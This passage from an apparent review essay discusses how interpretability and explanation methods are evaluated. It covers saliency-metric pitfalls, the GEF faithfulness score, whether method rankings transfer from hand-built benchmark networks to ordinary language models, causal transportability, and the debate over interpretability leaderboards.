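| GradCAM++ | 0.701 | 0.166 |
| GradCAM | 0.687 | 0.174 |

RISE did better than SHAPE on both scores for VGG16, another of the three classifiers tested, and the two methods were close on the third classifier. Chowdhury and colleagues consider the scores misleading because SHAPE's maps are splotches that people can hardly interpret, and they call for human assessment. But their argument is about how plausible the maps look to people. A network may depend on scattered pixels, in which case a splotchy map is the accurate one.

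SHAPE's masks are a better reason for doubt. They show each cell of a coarse grid with a probability of only 0.1, so most of the image is hidden. SHAPE therefore measures how the network responds to nearly empty images, which the deletion and insertion curves also include. A method can score well on both metrics by describing behaviour that never occurs with whole photographs.

### A single score without ground truth

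Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, propose replacing the many separate scores with one, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF). It compares distortions of the model's behaviour with distortions of its explanations, on the principle that the two should correspond. Hedström and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations ignored the curved, non-linear way models and explanation methods map inputs to outputs, so GEF uses differential geometry to account for this. GEF needs no threshold. They applied it to text, images and tables, with explanation methods ranging from local linear approximations to sparse autoencoders and language models that explain other models.

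A common test for such different methods is useful, but an explanation can change in step with a model without being faithful to it. Suppose a model computes ax₁ + bx₂ and an explanation always reports the weights in the wrong order, as (b, a). Whenever the model's weights change, the explanation changes by exactly the same distance, yet it credits each feature with the other's weight. A designer who knows a and b would notice the swap immediately.

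### Whether rankings carry over from built to ordinary models

Someone who doesn't trust scores without a known answer could instead choose the method that did best on a built system and use it on an ordinary model. This works only if the methods rank the same way on the ordinary model. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) states the minimum requirement for face recognition as follows: systems that rank higher on real photographs should also rank higher on synthetic ones.

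Synthetic benchmarks don't always meet this requirement. *GraphUniverse* (2025) compared how models that learn from networks, such as social networks, rank on synthetic and real data. Rankings on its own synthetic data correlated strongly with those on six real datasets. Rankings on GraphWorld, an older synthetic benchmark, matched the real rankings poorly, and some correlations were negative. The comparison left out simple baseline models because their predictably low ranks inflate the correlation.

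There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of explanation methods. It would be harder to do because researchers can know whose face is in a real photograph, but they have no known correct explanation of an ordinary model to compare against.

The circuit benchmark by Mueller and colleagues allows a rough check of whether method rankings on a known circuit carry over to ordinary language models, because it includes results for the same methods on both. For the six methods in the earlier IOI table, excluding random scores, the rank correlation between the known circuit and Qwen-2.5 is 0.61, while that between the known circuit and GPT-2 is −0.31. But the two ordinary models also correlate only weakly with each other, at 0.33, so the low agreement with GPT-2 may not be due to the known circuit's network being purpose-built. Removing exact patching alone changes the −0.31 to 0.29. The measure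 also differs between the known circuit and the ordinary models, since only the known circuit allows a comparison with true edges. Six methods and one known circuit are too few to establish whether the rankings carry over.

### The argument from causal transport

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to apply a trial's result to patients in another country. The theory of *transportability* specifies when they can. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that interpretability researchers should likewise state which quantity they want to know, which interventions they made, which alternative explanations the evidence leaves open, and when the conclusion should transfer.

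The work was motivated by earlier results that didn't hold under new conditions. Edits to a model's facts stopped working when somebody paraphrased the question, and probes that had read information accurately from a model's activations failed on new kinds of data. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That estimate depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", so it measures possible overstatement, not false findings.

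Joshi and colleagues propose transportability as a research direction for model edits. They don't apply it to rankings of explanation methods, but an invented example shows how it would work there. In the example, two circuit-finding methods differ in how well they handle spare pathways. The first two columns show the share of true edges that each method finds, and the last two are weighted averages.

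| | No spare pathways | Spare pathways | Benchmark (10% have spares) | Ordinary networks (60% have spares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Method B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

A does better than B on the benchmark but worse on ordinary networks, although neither method has changed. Anyone who knows the 60% figure can predict this reversal from the first two columns without knowing the true circuit of any ordinary network.

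The prediction requires that the benchmark include both types of network and that no other difference between built and ordinary networks affect the scores. The first condition is hard to meet with InterpBench because its training penalises spare pathways. The second is harder to check. Small gradients may have affected some methods on InterpBench. In text benchmarks, the way designers wrote the counterfactuals apparently reversed a ranking between CEBaB and LIBERTy. A useful benchmark would therefore report results separately for each property that might matter, since readers can't reweight an overall average.

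Some researchers would judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks instead of by whether they recover the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a conclusion about another task only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would pass the first and fail the second. This condition seems right, but it applies equally to benchmarks with known mechanisms. A method that finds the circuit in each of 16 small networks might do so by exploiting a property that those networks share.

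### The dispute over scoreboards

Researchers also disagree about whether interpretability should have leaderboards at all. Sceptics acknowledge that benchmarks have helped researchers build more capable models. Researchers competing to classify photographs can use a single accuracy figure to eliminate bad ideas quickly, even if the reasoning behind those ideas was careless. Sceptics argue that no such figure exists for understanding a network. Heat maps and sparse autoencoders both attracted great enthusiasm before studies showed that some of the apparent insights were noise or held only in selected cases. Sceptics conclude that interpretability researchers have to design their own safeguards and ask how each result might be misleading.

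Defenders of built test models respond that these models could supply the missing check. Researchers once applied standard neuroscience techniques to the 6502, a microprocessor whose workings are completely known, and got plausible results that missed how it processes information. They could recognize the failure because they knew the design. With enough realistic test models, a researcher would have to worry only about whether the models are realistic enough, rather than about every possible source of error.

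A sceptic would answer that a designer has to give up either realism or certainty. Nobody can be sure that a network trained in the ordinary way learned the intended algorithm, but if the designer forces it to learn that algorithm, both the training and the algorithm may be unlike anything in ordinary networks. On this view, built models are well worth having, but a higher score on InterpBench isn't progress in the way that a higher score on a test of general knowledge is.

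Both sides agree that the present test models are insufficient and that more are needed. The sceptic is right to doubt rising scores, because a method can improve by adapting to the hand-built networks. A failure is usually more informative than a rising score. If a method highlights an input that a hand-built network multiplies by zero, the explanation is wrong even if the network is unrealistic, and the method's users would need a reason to expect better on a network they can't check.

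### Which models have been explained

The language models in these studies are much less advanced than the leading systems of 2026. The networks with fully known mechanisms, from Tracr and InterpBench, are tiny and perform one task each. The largest ordinary model in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark is Llama-3.1 8B, and the largest that Zaman and Srivastava edited is Qwen2.5 72B. Concept-effect studies have tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only by changing their inputs and observing their answers. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Mayne and colleagues tested a wider range of models, but had no known mechanism to compare the explanations with.

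The current leading systems are much more capable, and most of their developers don't release the weights, so outside researchers can't search them for circuits or fine-tune a copy as F-Fidelity requires. There is also more to explain, because the newest systems can work for hours, use other software and make thousands of intermediate choices before they produce a result. The tests in these studies mostly concern a single output, such as a star rating, a name or a yes-or-no answer.
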